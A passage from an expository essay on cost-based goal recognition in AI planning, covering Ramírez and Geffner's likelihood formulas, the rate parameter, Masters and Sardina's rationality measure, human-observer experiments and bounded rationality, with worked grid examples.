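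The observer needs the same ability, because it has to work out what the low-cost plans would have been. Ramírez and Geffner tested their 2010 method on problems in which an agent follows an optimal plan to stack lettered blocks into one of 20 words. When the observer saw every action and used a planner that finds optimal plans, the true word was always among its top-rated candidates, but each problem took about 2,100 seconds. With a fast planner that accepts the first plan it finds, the time fell to 53 seconds and the success rate to 73%. The agent was equally rational in both cases, so the additional errors came from the observer's planning.

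Finally, a customer who has decided not to buy anything may walk slowly towards the exit, past a security guard, with her hands in view. She has nothing to hide, but if the guard assumes that customers walk briskly when they leave, he will think she is still looking at the shelves. One could treat this as a difference in costs, since being taken for a thief is a cost to her. But the case needs a separate premise, because that cost depends on what the guard is thinking, which a map of the shop doesn't show.

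### An actor with different costs

Masters and Vered report that goal-recognition research usually assumes that actor and observer share the whole model of the world, including the costs. This is convenient because the observer can then ask, "If I were performing those actions, what would I be trying to achieve?" Newell's observer made predictions in much the same way.

The route to A by way of B, which takes 18 moves when 10 would be enough, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the actor is a robot with small wheels and the cells marked `#` are carpeted. Rolling onto a carpeted cell costs the robot 3, and rolling onto any other cell costs it 1. The observer thinks every move costs 1.

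```
row 6    A  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  B
row 5    #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  .
row 4    #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  .
row 3    #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  .
row 2    #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  .
row 1    #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  .
row 0    .  .  .  .  S  .  .  .  .
column   0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
```

| Route to A | Cost to the observer | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then up across the carpet | 10 | 20 |
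| Right, up the edge, and back through B | 18 | 18 |

The robot takes a route through B, which is optimal by its own costs. For the first ten moves, the route looks like an optimal plan for reaching B, so the observer wrongly infers that B is the goal. When the robot continues past B, it has wasted moves by the observer's costs whichever goal it has. The path still looks less wasteful for B than for A until the robot's fifth step back along the top row, when the observer begins to favour A. The observer therefore identifies the correct goal only after the robot has begun to look irrational.

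An observer who learns about the carpet can correct the mistake. To infer the costs, the observer needs evidence beyond the route, such as a look at the robot's wheels or a record of earlier trips on which its goal was known. Almost any route can be made to look optimal by assuming low costs for the moves the actor made and high costs for all the others. The exploding refrigerator example has the same problem, with invented beliefs instead of invented costs.

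Masters and Sardina suggest three reasons why an agent may seem less rational than the observer expected. It may be deceptive, it may be "actually irrational", for example because it is drunk, or it may have a cost model the observer did not anticipate. The observer can't tell which from the agent's wasted moves alone.

### Experiments on human observers

From a very early age, people seem to expect agents to act efficiently. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum describe studies by Gergely, Csibra and others in which infants between six and twelve months old watched simple shapes move on a screen. The infants expected a shape to take an efficient path to its goal, even after the surroundings changed. Liu and Spelke (2016) describe this expectation as a belief that agents minimise the cost of their actions.

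Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested adults with a numerical model, which they called inverse planning. Their opening example is a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns round and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic path to a single goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished one errand and be rushing to the next. They built a model of the observer for each explanation. In all three, the actor tends to take short paths but sometimes fails to. A fourth model took the actor's goal to be whatever its latest move brought it closer to.

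In the first experiment, 16 people watched dots move around a 17-by-9 grid with three marked goals and a wall. The researchers told them that the dots were intelligent aliens heading for goals. The animations stopped partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw complete trips to a single marked goal and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point. The table gives the average correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

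| Model of the actor | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The most revealing trials had a gap in the wall. When an alien went round the wall instead of through the gap, people thought it less likely to be going to the goal that the gap was a short cut to. The same path did not count against that goal when there was no gap, so people were comparing what the alien did with what it could have done. At one point in these trials, the latest moves fitted two goals equally well, but people still rated one nearly twice as likely because of how the alien had passed the wall. The latest-move model did not predict this, although it did almost as well as the best model overall because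 the two models made similar predictions on most trials.

The fixed-goal model did worst in all three experiments, and it is the closest of the four to ordinary cost-based goal recognition, which also assumes one unchanging goal. When an alien made a detour, this model could explain it only as erratic movement. People preferred to think that the alien had changed its mind or, in the third experiment, that it had wanted to stop somewhere on the way. They kept the assumption of efficiency and revised the goal, which an observer with a fixed list of final destinations can't do.

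The results support a broad expectation of efficiency better than they support any exact cost model. The researchers set the cost of a straight move at 1 and of a diagonal move at the square root of 2, but did not tell the participants this. They say future research should test such assumptions directly. They had also told participants that the aliens were intelligent. In the second experiment they added that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go", and the aliens were more erratic in the best-fitting models. The wording may have caused this, although the task was also harder.

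Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum found the same sensitivity to alternatives when two agents interact. They showed 20 people pairs of moving dots and asked whether each dot was approaching or avoiding the other. When the researchers moved a gap in a wall without changing the dots' movements, a dot whose purpose had been unclear now seemed to be approaching. A model that used only the direction of movement gave the same answer in both cases.

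### Costs and habits that people take into account

People also infer costs from actions. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants read short scenarios about food. If someone ate a particular food, participants inferred that the person wanted it, and more strongly when getting it took effort. If the scenario didn't describe the physical situation, they inferred that the action had been fairly easy. Their inferences also depended on the characters' relationship. When two people in a formal relationship bit into the same burrito, participants were more likely to suppose that the less awkward option would have taken a lot of effort, perhaps because the cutlery was far away. They treated embarrassment as a cost that depends on the relationship, which a cost model based only on distance would leave out.

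An observer who compares only the costs of moves ignores pauses, which can also be evidence of an agent's goal. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, participants (100 recruited, five excluded) solved Sokoban puzzles, then watched another player on the same maps and judged which of two goals the player had. Actions influenced their judgements most, but thinking time also had an effect, especially when the actions were uninformative. Using thinking time made sense, because the participants themselves had paused at the crucial step for an average of 2.8 seconds when the goal was easy and 7.8 seconds when it was hard.

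People also learn how a particular individual moves. In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger proposed that observers judge efficiency against the agent's own baseline instead of an objective standard. In their first experiment, people quickly learned an agent's idiosyncratic movements and discounted them when inferring its goal. In the second, people explained unnecessary movements in their own words, and whether they mentioned a goal depended on how efficient the movement was for that agent, not on how efficient the path was objectively. For example, if a colleague who normally cuts corners takes one wide, it suggests that he wanted something on the other side, but nobody would look for a reason if he always took corners wide.

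*Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (Treger and Kaminka, 2022) presents a more direct challenge. It reanalyses an experiment by Berkovitz and Parush in which thirty people watched a robot arm move towards one of two equally distant objects and pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which. Each person saw 14 movements in random order, seven towards each object, ranging from a straight line to a wide curve. People answered fastest when the arm kept farthest away from the other object. This path was the straight line for one object but the least efficient path for the other. People were slowest on paths that overlapped with a path to the other object, even though they saw only one movement at a time.

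Treger and Kaminka simulated the movements and recorded when several cost-based algorithms identified the right object. Three of them, including Ramírez and Geffner's, did so at identical points, and those points accounted for 39% of the variation in people's response times. For movements towards one of the objects, the figure was 9%, because the algorithms always identified that object early while people's times varied.

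Cost-based inference may be able to explain the fast responses to the widest curve, because a cost-based observer compares how inefficient a path is for reaching each object. A path that bends away from the other object is inefficient for reaching its target, but even more inefficient for reaching the other object. The slow responses are harder to explain. If the arm moves straight towards an object, a cost-based observer has no reason to hesitate merely because some curved path to the other object would have begun the same way.

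Treger and Kaminka think that people hesitated because they remembered such curved paths from earlier trials. Their algorithm compares a movement with remembered routes and estimates the cost of continuing along the closest one. It accounted for 69% of the variation in response times, and 80% when they removed each movement from the algorithm's memory before testing it on that movement. They designed the algorithm after seeing how older ones had failed on this experiment, and they have not yet tested it against people's responses in a different task. Only two of the 14 movements were optimal, so the participants soon had good reason to stop expecting direct movements from this arm. Their hesitation is therefore compatible with their having expected efficiency at the start.

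## From cost to probability, and the problem of wasted effort

An observer who assumes that actors prefer low-cost plans still needs a way to infer goals from costs. For each candidate goal, Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 rule compares the cost of an optimal plan with the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes all the observed actions in the order they occurred. The observer keeps the goal if the two costs are equal and discards it otherwise.

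After a first step left on the nine-by-seven grid, the two numbers are both 10 for A but 10 and 12 for B, so the observer keeps A and discards B.

Planners don't normally accept observations as input, so Ramírez and Geffner rewrite the planning problem. They attach a marker to each observed action. A marker switches on only if the plan includes its action after the previously observed one, and the goal now also requires every marker to be on. In one of their examples, someone rearranges six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees the person take T off A, take R off E, and later pick up T. Each word takes 14 actions from the starting pile. Only "tray" still takes 14 when the plan has to include all three observed actions, so the observer infers "tray".

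In tests with about 20 candidate words, the rule left 10.3 words on average when the observer saw a tenth of the actions, 2.1 when it saw half and 1.2 when it saw them all. Every observation in these tests came from an optimal plan, so the rule could not discard the true goal as it had on the 11-by-11 grid. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledged that the rule filters goals without weighing them, and suggested using the difference between the two costs as a weight.

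*Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) loosens the filter instead. A goal stays on the list if some plan for it fits the observations and is no more suboptimal than the plan the actor followed. Applying this definition requires knowing the true goal, so researchers can use it to score a recognition method on problems they have set themselves, but an observer in the field can't use it.

### The 2010 formula

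To find the probability of a goal, Bayes' rule multiplies the goal's prior probability by its likelihood, which is how probable the observed actions would be if the actor had that goal. The priors are given as part of the problem, so the observer needs a way to calculate likelihoods from costs.

Ramírez and Geffner compare the cheapest plan for the goal that includes the observations with the cheapest plan that does not. The cost difference is the first cost minus the second. They then assume a Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use for systems whose states become exponentially less probable as their energy rises. Here the cost of a plan takes the place of energy:

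```
P(observations | goal)     is proportional to  e^(−β × cost with the observations)
P(no such observations | goal)  is proportional to  e^(−β × cost without them)
```

An actor with a given goal either produces the observations or doesn't, so these two probabilities must add up to 1. Dividing the first by their sum gives the likelihood:

```
likelihood = 1 / (1 + e^(β × cost difference))
```

The observer multiplies each goal's likelihood by its prior, then normalises the results by dividing each by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

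When the actor steps left, the lowest-cost plan for A costs 10 with that step and 10 without it, because the actor could have started by going up instead. The cost difference is 0, so the likelihood of the step is 0.50. For B, the lowest-cost plan costs 12 with the step and 10 without it. The difference is 2, which gives a likelihood of 0.12 when β is 1. If the priors are equal, the probability of A is 0.50 divided by 0.62, or 0.81. If B was nine times as probable as A beforehand, its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.68, and B is still the better guess.

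The formula assumes a preference for lower-cost plans. It also assumes that the single best plan accounts for nearly all of the likelihood, so the number of plans doesn't matter. Ramírez and Geffner call this second assumption an approximation, and say it is reasonable when lower-cost plans are much more likely than higher-cost ones and the best plans are unique or differ in cost. It works poorly on an open grid, which has hundreds of equally good plans. If an actor going to A chose at random among the 210 optimal plans, it would start with a step left 40% of the time, which is close to the formula's 0.50. But only one of the 210 plans begins with four steps left, and the formula still gives that opening a likelihood of 0.50.

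### The rate parameter

The constant β, or rate parameter, controls how strongly the observer reacts to a cost difference. After the step left, the probability of A is only 0.53 if β is 0.1, but 0.995 if β is 3. As β approaches zero, the observer's beliefs approach its priors, whatever the actor does.

In their paper, Ramírez and Geffner say only that β is positive. Masters and Sardina found a short discussion in Ramírez's doctoral thesis, which presents β as a way for developers to soften the assumption that the actor minimises cost. The thesis and the published code both set it to 1. This value is arbitrary because β multiplies the cost difference, so its effect depends on the unit of cost. If each cell is two paces wide, an observer who counts paces instead of cells and leaves β at 1 gets a cost difference of 4 for B and gives A a probability of 0.97 on the same evidence. So β has to represent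 both how careful the actor is and how large a unit of cost is, and a value that worked on one map may be far too high or too low on another.

### A simpler baseline

Finding the lowest-cost plan that *avoids* the observations is awkward, because the plan may include some of the observed actions, or even all of them, as long as it does not include them all in the observed order. A simpler baseline is the optimal cost from the start, ignoring the observations. The cost difference for a goal is then the cost the actor has wasted if it is pursuing that goal.

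The two baselines give the same answer for the step left, but they can disagree. Suppose there is a third goal, M, directly above the start at (4,6), and the actor's first move is up. This step wastes no moves for A, B or M, so the simpler baseline gives each a probability of one third. But going straight up is the only optimal plan for M, and a plan that avoids that first step would take 8 moves instead of 6. Under the 2010 baseline, M has a cost difference of −2 and a probability of 0.47, with 0.27 each for A and B. Ramírez and Geffner chose their baseline because an actor going to M would almost have to start by going up, while one going to A could easily have done something else.

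Masters and Sardina (2019) prove in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* that the baselines disagree only in cases of this kind, where the observations fit optimal plans for several goals and include the only optimal way of reaching one of them. The simpler baseline also takes less than half the time to compute. It is the only sensible choice in continuous space, because an actor could avoid any observed path by deviating from it slightly, with almost no increase in path cost.

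Masters and Sardina also found that, in navigation, an observer can rank the goals using only the actor's start and present position, because the cost of the path so far is the same for every goal. At the start, A and B are both 10 moves away. From (3,0), A is 9 moves away and B is 11. Airport staff could therefore check a traveller's position once, without having tracked her to the newsagent, the toilets and the café.

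This works best with a plain exponential, which leaves out the 1 in the denominator and scores each goal as e^(−β × cost difference). After the step left, the scores are 1 for A and 0.14 for B, and A's probability is 0.88 rather than 0.81. The cost of the path so far then cancels out, so the probabilities, like the ranking, depend only on where the actor started and where it is now. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues were still using this version in 2026, in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*. The disadvantage is that the goals get the same probabilities whether a traveller walked straight to a spot or circled the terminal for an hour before reaching it.

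### Ratios instead of differences

*Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring* (Vered, Kaminka and Biham) scores each goal by dividing its optimal cost by the lowest cost of any plan that includes the observations. A score of 1 means no wasted effort. After the agent steps left, goal A scores 10/10 and goal B scores 10/12, and normalising gives A a probability of 0.55.

Vered and colleagues preferred a ratio because earlier work by Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka had found that ratios agree with people's judgements of intention. They also thought that a difference would give misleading results when costs are large. Two wasted moves matter more in a trip of ten than in a trip of a thousand. A ratio also avoids the problem with units, since counting paces instead of cells doubles both costs and leaves the score unchanged.

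They compared the two approaches on 12 problems in a simulated three-dimensional space with six goals. Each goal had one near-optimal path and one with a detour that passed close to other goals. The ratio did better on all three measures: how early the observer settled on the true goal, how high it ranked that goal along the way, and how often it ranked it first. The sample is small, and because all three measures depend only on the order of the goals, the test can't show whether the probabilities were sensible. Nineteen people tried the same problems. The detours generally impaired their judgements more than the algorithm's, which suggests that people rely heavily on assuming that the actor is taking an efficient route.

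Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, kept the ratio and worked on speed. With six goals and ten observations arriving one at a time, the 2010 method runs the planner 120 times. Their method needs at most 66 runs, and six in the best case. Part of the saving comes from permanently dropping any goal that the actor turns away from by more than a chosen angle, which they call risky. For example, the robot that avoids carpet is going to A but begins by rolling right, about 124 degrees away from the straight line to A. An observer with a threshold of 90 degrees would permanently discard the true goal on the first move.

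Persiani and Hellström put the ratio inside a Boltzmann formula with a temperature that acts as the inverse of β, so a lower temperature gives sharper probabilities. This keeps the same ranking as the plain ratio but lets the designer choose how decisive the observer should be. The table shows each method's result after the step left, with equal priors.

| Method | Probability of A | Probability of B |
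|---|---|---|
| 2009 rule | Keeps A | Discards B |
| 2010 formula, β = 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Plain exponential, β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Cost ratio | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Cost ratio, temperature 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

All of them favour A, and the actor's behaviour so far cannot show which number is right. Their differences become more serious once the actor starts to waste effort.

### How wasted effort raises confidence

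Masters and Sardina call one sequence of actions strictly less rational than another if it costs more for every goal, and *uniformly* less rational if the extra cost is also the same for every goal. Suppose an actor steps left to (3,0) and then walks a ten-move loop back to (3,0). Reaching either A or B then takes ten more moves than it would without the loop, so the sequence with the loop is uniformly less rational. A zigzag can also be uniformly less rational if it brings the actor closer to every goal by the same amount, but by a longer path than necessary.

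Stepping up, back down and then left adds two moves if the goal is A and four if it is B, compared with a single step up. The longer sequence is strictly less rational than the single step, but not uniformly so, because it also favours A.

A loop is not evidence for either goal, so an observer's probabilities should stay where they were, or perhaps move closer together, since the actor no longer looks as if it is heading anywhere. But under the 2010 formula, the ten-move loop raises the probability of A from 0.81 to 0.88. Masters and Sardina proved that if one goal is the most probable given some behaviour, it always becomes more probable given any behaviour that is uniformly less rational.

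| Behaviour | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | A's lead over B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step left | 0.50 | 0.12 | 4.2 to 1 | 0.81 |
| Step left, two wasted moves | 0.12 | 0.018 | 6.6 to 1 | 0.87 |
| Step left, ten-move loop | 0.000045 | 0.0000061 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |

The 1 in the denominator causes this. After the step left, the exponential for A is 1, so adding 1 to it halves A's score. The exponential for B is already 7.4, so adding 1 reduces B's score by only 12%. The formula therefore reduces the leading goal's score by a larger proportion than the other goal's. After ten wasted moves, both exponentials are so large that adding 1 makes no practical difference, and A has its full lead of 7.4 to 1.

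In the last row, the actor's behaviour had a probability of about 1 in 22,000 if the actor was going to A and 1 in 163,000 if it was going to B. Neither goal explains the behaviour well, but normalisation keeps only the ratio between the two likelihoods, so the observer can't tell from the normalised probabilities that both likelihoods were low.

Masters and Sardina had met the same effect earlier without recognising it. Their navigation formula left out the path so far, which lowered every cost difference and made the probabilities flatter than those of the 2010 formula. On the grid, the step to the left would give A a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.81. They attributed this to a loss of numerical precision and added a large constant to correct it. The constant worked because it acted like wasted effort, raising all the costs until the extra 1 no longer mattered.

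To measure the effect, they simulated an actor on an 11-by-11 grid with three goals. The actor follows a path to goal 1 that looks optimal until it reaches a certain cell, then walks in loops that keep bringing it back to that cell. The table gives the probability of goal 1 on each visit to the cell.

| Formula | First visit | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 formula, β = 1 | 0.969 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
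| 2010 formula, β = 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Cost ratio | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

With β at 1, the increase is too small to matter in practice because the observer was already nearly certain. The increase is easier to see with β at 0.1, which is unfortunate because a developer who expected an erratic actor would choose a low β.

A plain exponential fixes this fault. On the nine-by-seven grid, it gives A a probability of 0.88 both before and after the loop. But an observer whose confidence is unchanged after watching an actor walk in a circle is still ignoring some of the evidence.

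### The pull of distant goals

The ratio has a different flaw. Wasted moves lower the score of a goal near the start more than the score of a distant one. Suppose the candidates are A, ten moves from the start, and a coffee machine in the bottom left-hand corner, four moves from the start. The actor takes three steps left, which wastes no moves for either goal, so the ratio rates them equally. It is now one step from the coffee machine. If it then walks a ten-move loop back to the same spot, the score for A is 10/20, or 0.50, and the score for the machine is 4/14, or 0.29. The probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.64, although the loop is no evidence of where the actor was going.

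The same amount of waste is a smaller proportion of a longer journey, so the more distant goal loses less of its score. Masters and Sardina proved that if an actor wastes enough effort equally for all goals, the ratio will always give a more distant goal a higher score than a nearer one. There is some reason to allow more waste on longer journeys, which offer more opportunities to take a wrong turning. But with enough looping, the actor's position no longer affects the probabilities, which settle in proportion to the goals' distances from the start, at 0.71 for A and 0.29 for the coffee machine. According to Masters and Sardina, a method by Sohrabi and colleagues has the opposite bias and penalises the most distant goal.

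In their second simulation, the actor again starts on an optimal path to goal 1, the most distant goal, then zigzags around the grid. The table shows the top-rated goal at five points along the path.

| Point on the path | 2010 formula, β = 1 | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| v | Goal 1, 0.97 | Goal 1, 0.45 |
| w | Goal 3, 0.98 | Goal 3, 0.36 |
| x | Goal 2, 0.61 | Goal 1, 0.37 |
| y | Goal 1, 0.995 | Goal 1, 0.42 |
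| z | Goal 3, 0.61 | Goal 1, 0.36 |

An observer using the 2010 formula is nearly certain of goal 1, then of goal 3, then of goal 1 again. Each judgement looks reliable on its own, so only someone who had kept a record would notice the changes. The ratio is steadier, but mostly because it has started to favour the distant goal wherever the actor goes. It also gives goal 1 a probability below 0.5 at v, even though the actor has only followed an optimal path to that goal. A security system that raises an alarm only at a probability of, say, 0.8 might never raise one.

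### Letting the behaviour set β

Masters and Sardina's repair uses the ratio to judge how rational the actor seems and the cost difference to judge where it is going. Their rationality measure is the highest of the ratio scores, before normalisation:

```
rationality measure = the largest value, over all candidate goals, of
                      optimal cost / cost with the observations
```

The rationality measure is 1 if the behaviour fits an optimal plan for at least one candidate goal. It falls below 1 only when the actor is wasting effort whichever of those goals it has. The method then uses the plain exponential, with β equal to the rationality measure raised to a power γ (gamma), which the developer chooses.

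After the step left and the ten-move loop, the scores are 10/20 for A and 10/22 for B, so the rationality measure is 0.5. With γ = 2, β is 0.25, and the probability of A falls from 0.88 to 0.62. A second loop would lower it to 0.56. In the looping simulation, the probability of goal 1 falls from 0.98 on the first visit to 0.58 on the second and 0.34 on the tenth, barely above the one-in-three chance of a random guess among the three goals. This adds little computation because the optimal costs from the starting position never change, so the observer can store them.

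The developer still has to choose γ by hand. After one loop on the nine-by-seven grid, A's probability is 0.73 if γ is 1 and 0.56 if γ is 3. Choosing γ is probably less risky than choosing β, because γ has no effect while the actor behaves efficiently. The problem with units remains because the formula still multiplies β by a cost difference.

An observer could get a similar result from Bayes' rule alone by treating β as unknown. Suppose it thinks β is equally likely to be 1, for a careful actor, or 0.1, for a careless one, and uses the 2010 formula for each. After the step left, the probability of A is 0.64. After the loop, it falls to 0.54, because a careful actor would almost never walk in a circle, so the observer now relies almost entirely on the flatter probabilities for a careless one. This takes more work than the rationality measure, but it uses the tiny likelihoods that normalisation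 discards, and it explains why confidence falls.

A strictly less rational sequence does not always bring the probabilities of two distinguishable goals closer together under Masters and Sardina's formula, although they state that it does. After a single step up on the nine-by-seven grid, A and B are equally probable. Stepping up, down and left is strictly less rational, yet the formula then gives A a probability of 0.80, because the last step is real evidence for A. Their proof accounts only for the fall in β, so it works when the extra cost is the same for every goal. In their own zigzag example, the rationality measure falls between x and y, but the probability of the top-rated goal rises from 0.39 to 0.60. This seems the right result, since an erratic actor can still reveal where it is going.

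### What the repair leaves unchanged

The repair never changes the order of the goals. Masters and Sardina present this as a virtue, and it does let an observer adopt the formula without changing which goal is rated most likely. But if the top-rated goal was wrong, it stays at the top with a lower probability. The ranking still comes from cost differences, and in Vered and colleagues' 12 problems the ratio ranked goals better.

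The robot that avoids carpet would mislead an observer using the new formula almost as badly as one using the old formula. For ten moves, its route looks like an optimal plan for B, so the rationality measure is 1, and when the robot reaches B, the observer is more than 99.9% sure that B is the goal. Three steps beyond B, as the robot heads back towards A, the measure has fallen to 0.63 and the observer's confidence in B to 0.69. The formula reduces confidence only after the actor has wasted effort relative to every goal on the list, so an observer with the wrong cost model gets no warning before then.

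Confidence also recovers slowly. Suppose the actor on the grid walks its ten-move loop and then goes straight to A. When it arrives, the loop still accounts for half the cost of the trip, so the measure is 0.5 and the probability of A is only 0.88. Without the loop, the probability would be above 0.999. Masters and Sardina left for future work the question of how to restore confidence in an actor that is "back on track".

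The measure also cannot distinguish error from deceit, because it depends only on how much effort the actor wasted. A low score could prompt a human to look more closely, but it would not indicate what to look for. Masters and Sardiña returned to rational and irrational agents in *Expecting the unexpected* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Masters and colleagues cite that article for the view that when behaviour is not rational, goal recognition can flag the problem but not solve it.

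Some behaviour is misleading without being wasteful. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who may be walking to a grocery shop in the north-east or to work in the south-east. Two routes to the shop take equally long, and she always chooses the one that goes north first, through a park. Today she starts by walking east, which is efficient for either destination, so a cost-based observer rates the two about equally likely and the rationality measure is at its maximum of 1. But anyone who knew her habits would say she was going to work.

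Elhadad and colleagues therefore drop the assumption that the actor is close to optimal. For each goal, they train a model to imitate recordings of an agent pursuing that goal, then see which model best matches the new behaviour. In one test, an agent on a small grid turned round on the spot before every action, which wasted effort and gave no clue to its goal. With six candidate goals and 30% of the path visible, their simplest version had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.57 for an older method that learns optimal behaviour by trial and error. With only two goals and a tenth of the path visible, the older method was slightly ahead, at 0.83 to 0.80.

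They did not compare their method with the self-adjusting formula, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement a better choice of β could have achieved. Their method also needs recordings of earlier trips with known goals, seven for each goal in the grid test, and airport staff watching a stranger have no such recordings.

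## Bounded rationality and why it is set aside

The rate parameter allows for an actor's mistakes without explaining them. One common cause is that good plans take time and effort to find. The economist Herbert Simon made this point about economic theory in the 1950s. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, explains that the theory of rational choice demanded more information and computation than any real agent has. Simon introduced the term *bounded rationality* for the rationality that limited agents can achieve.

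Simon thought that people usually *satisfice*. They set a standard for what is good enough, called an aspiration level, and take the first option that meets it. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) find it surprising that bounded rationality has remained largely separate from AI. This separation is especially surprising in goal recognition, because Newell traced his principle of rationality partly to Simon's work.

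### Four standards of rationality

AI researchers have several other standards of rationality, which are easy to confuse with Simon's. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines three of the standards below.

Suppose a hospital robot has to take an urgent blood sample to the laboratory. It has a complete map showing 20 routes, but it needs a minute to work out how long any one of them would take. The quickest takes 10 minutes.

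Under *perfect rationality*, an agent maximises its expected utility at every instant, given the information it has. The robot would set off at once on the quickest route. Real robots can't generally do this, because working out the best action takes time. Under *calculative rationality*, an agent eventually finds the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. The robot checks all 20 routes and then takes the quickest. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long.

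A satisficing robot might have an aspiration level of 15 minutes and stop at the fourth route it checks, which takes exactly 15 minutes. Under *bounded optimality*, the robot runs the program that performs best on the trips it will have to make, out of all the programs its hardware can run. That program might calculate nothing and always follow the main corridor, which takes 13 minutes on this trip.

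| Robot | Minutes thinking | Minutes travelling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Calculatively rational | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Satisficing | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Bounded-optimal | 0 | 13 | 13 |

Bounded optimality is a property of the program, so a robot running a bounded-optimal program can still do badly on a particular day, for example if someone has blocked a corridor. A satisficing program could be bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same hardware. Russell and Subramanian object that Simon's approach gave no general way to find out whether this is the case. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but they took the satisficing design itself for granted.

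An observer who records only the robot's route can't tell perfect rationality from calculative rationality. The satisficing robot appears to waste five minutes, and the bounded-optimal robot appears to waste three. The bounded-optimal robot's apparent waste is misleading, because no program it could run would do better over all its trips, but a cost-based observer would still attribute the three minutes to error.

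### Reasons for ignoring an actor's limits

Masters and Vered found that goal-recognition papers often leave their assumptions implicit, and that the default assumption is usually the simplest one. Readers therefore have to piece together the case for ignoring an actor's limits.

Newell openly gave one reason for setting bounded rationality aside, which is that the knowledge level leaves out processing by design. This makes prediction easier, but the predictions may be wrong when a problem is hard. The people who tried the impossible Sokoban puzzles set by Zhang and colleagues knew the rules and could see the whole map. At the knowledge level, they therefore knew from the start that the puzzles were impossible, but most realised it only after several moves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives a more extreme example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak.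 Someone with only 140 independent beliefs would have about 1.4 × 10^42 combinations to check for consistency, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years.

Another reason to set bounded rationality aside is convenience. Once the observer has a map and a cost for each move, every goal has exactly one optimal cost, whichever planner calculates it. The cost a limited actor incurs also depends on how and for how long it searches, and sometimes on luck. So in their 2010 paper, Ramírez and Geffner could use planners that other people had written for other purposes.

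But an optimal cost can be well defined and still very hard to compute, as Ramírez and Geffner's slow runs with an optimal planner showed. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, note that an observer would need an optimal solution for every candidate goal, and call this "deeply intractable" outside the simplest problems. An observer can switch to a faster planner that accepts worse plans, as Ramírez and Geffner also did. This brings the limits of the observer's planner into the model, and there is no reason to expect the actor to have the same limits.

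A better reason to set bounded rationality aside is that modelling an actor's limits requires a theory of how the actor plans, which observers such as airport staff watching a stranger don't have. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi make a similar point about programs that predict an opponent's behaviour, which often need restrictive assumptions and some prior knowledge of the opponent. However, unlimited computation is also an assumption about how the actor plans, and it is certainly false on hard problems, so a rough guess at the actor's limits may be closer to the truth than assuming none.

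One could also defend the omission as a first approximation. Physics students learn about forces without friction and add friction later, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosophers who defend ideal agents in the same way. These philosophers mostly study how agents *ought* to think, which is why they can argue that human limits are irrelevant. An observer, however, wants to know what an actor will do, and the actor's limits affect that.

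People must also be able to improve the approximation by adding detail. Russell and Subramanian agree with the AI pioneer John McCarthy that, in the early days of the field, it was probably right to study what programs could do in principle before what they could do in practice. But they doubt that calculatively rational designs are a good starting point for bounded-optimal ones, although they admit they have not proved this. Similarly, in goal recognition, adding β to a model of an optimal actor may not produce a good model of a limited one.

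### Random errors and a planner's errors

A last reason to leave out an actor's limits is that β may already account for the actor's mistakes, depending on what kind they are.

Suppose somebody builds a wall on the nine-by-seven grid, in the cells marked `X`.

```
row 6    A  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  B
row 5    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 4    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 3    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
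row 2    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 1    .  .  .  .  X  X  X  X  X
row 0    .  .  .  .  S  .  .  .  .
column   0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
```

The four cells to the right of the start are now a dead end. An actor going to B must first go left, and its optimal plan costs 12. An optimal plan for A still costs 10.

The actor has the whole map but searches only a few moves ahead, then heads for whichever cell looks closest to its goal. If it is going to B, it walks right into the dead end, reaches the corner after four moves and has to plan again. This time it searches for longer, finds the way round and walks back. If it is going to A, it never enters the dead end.

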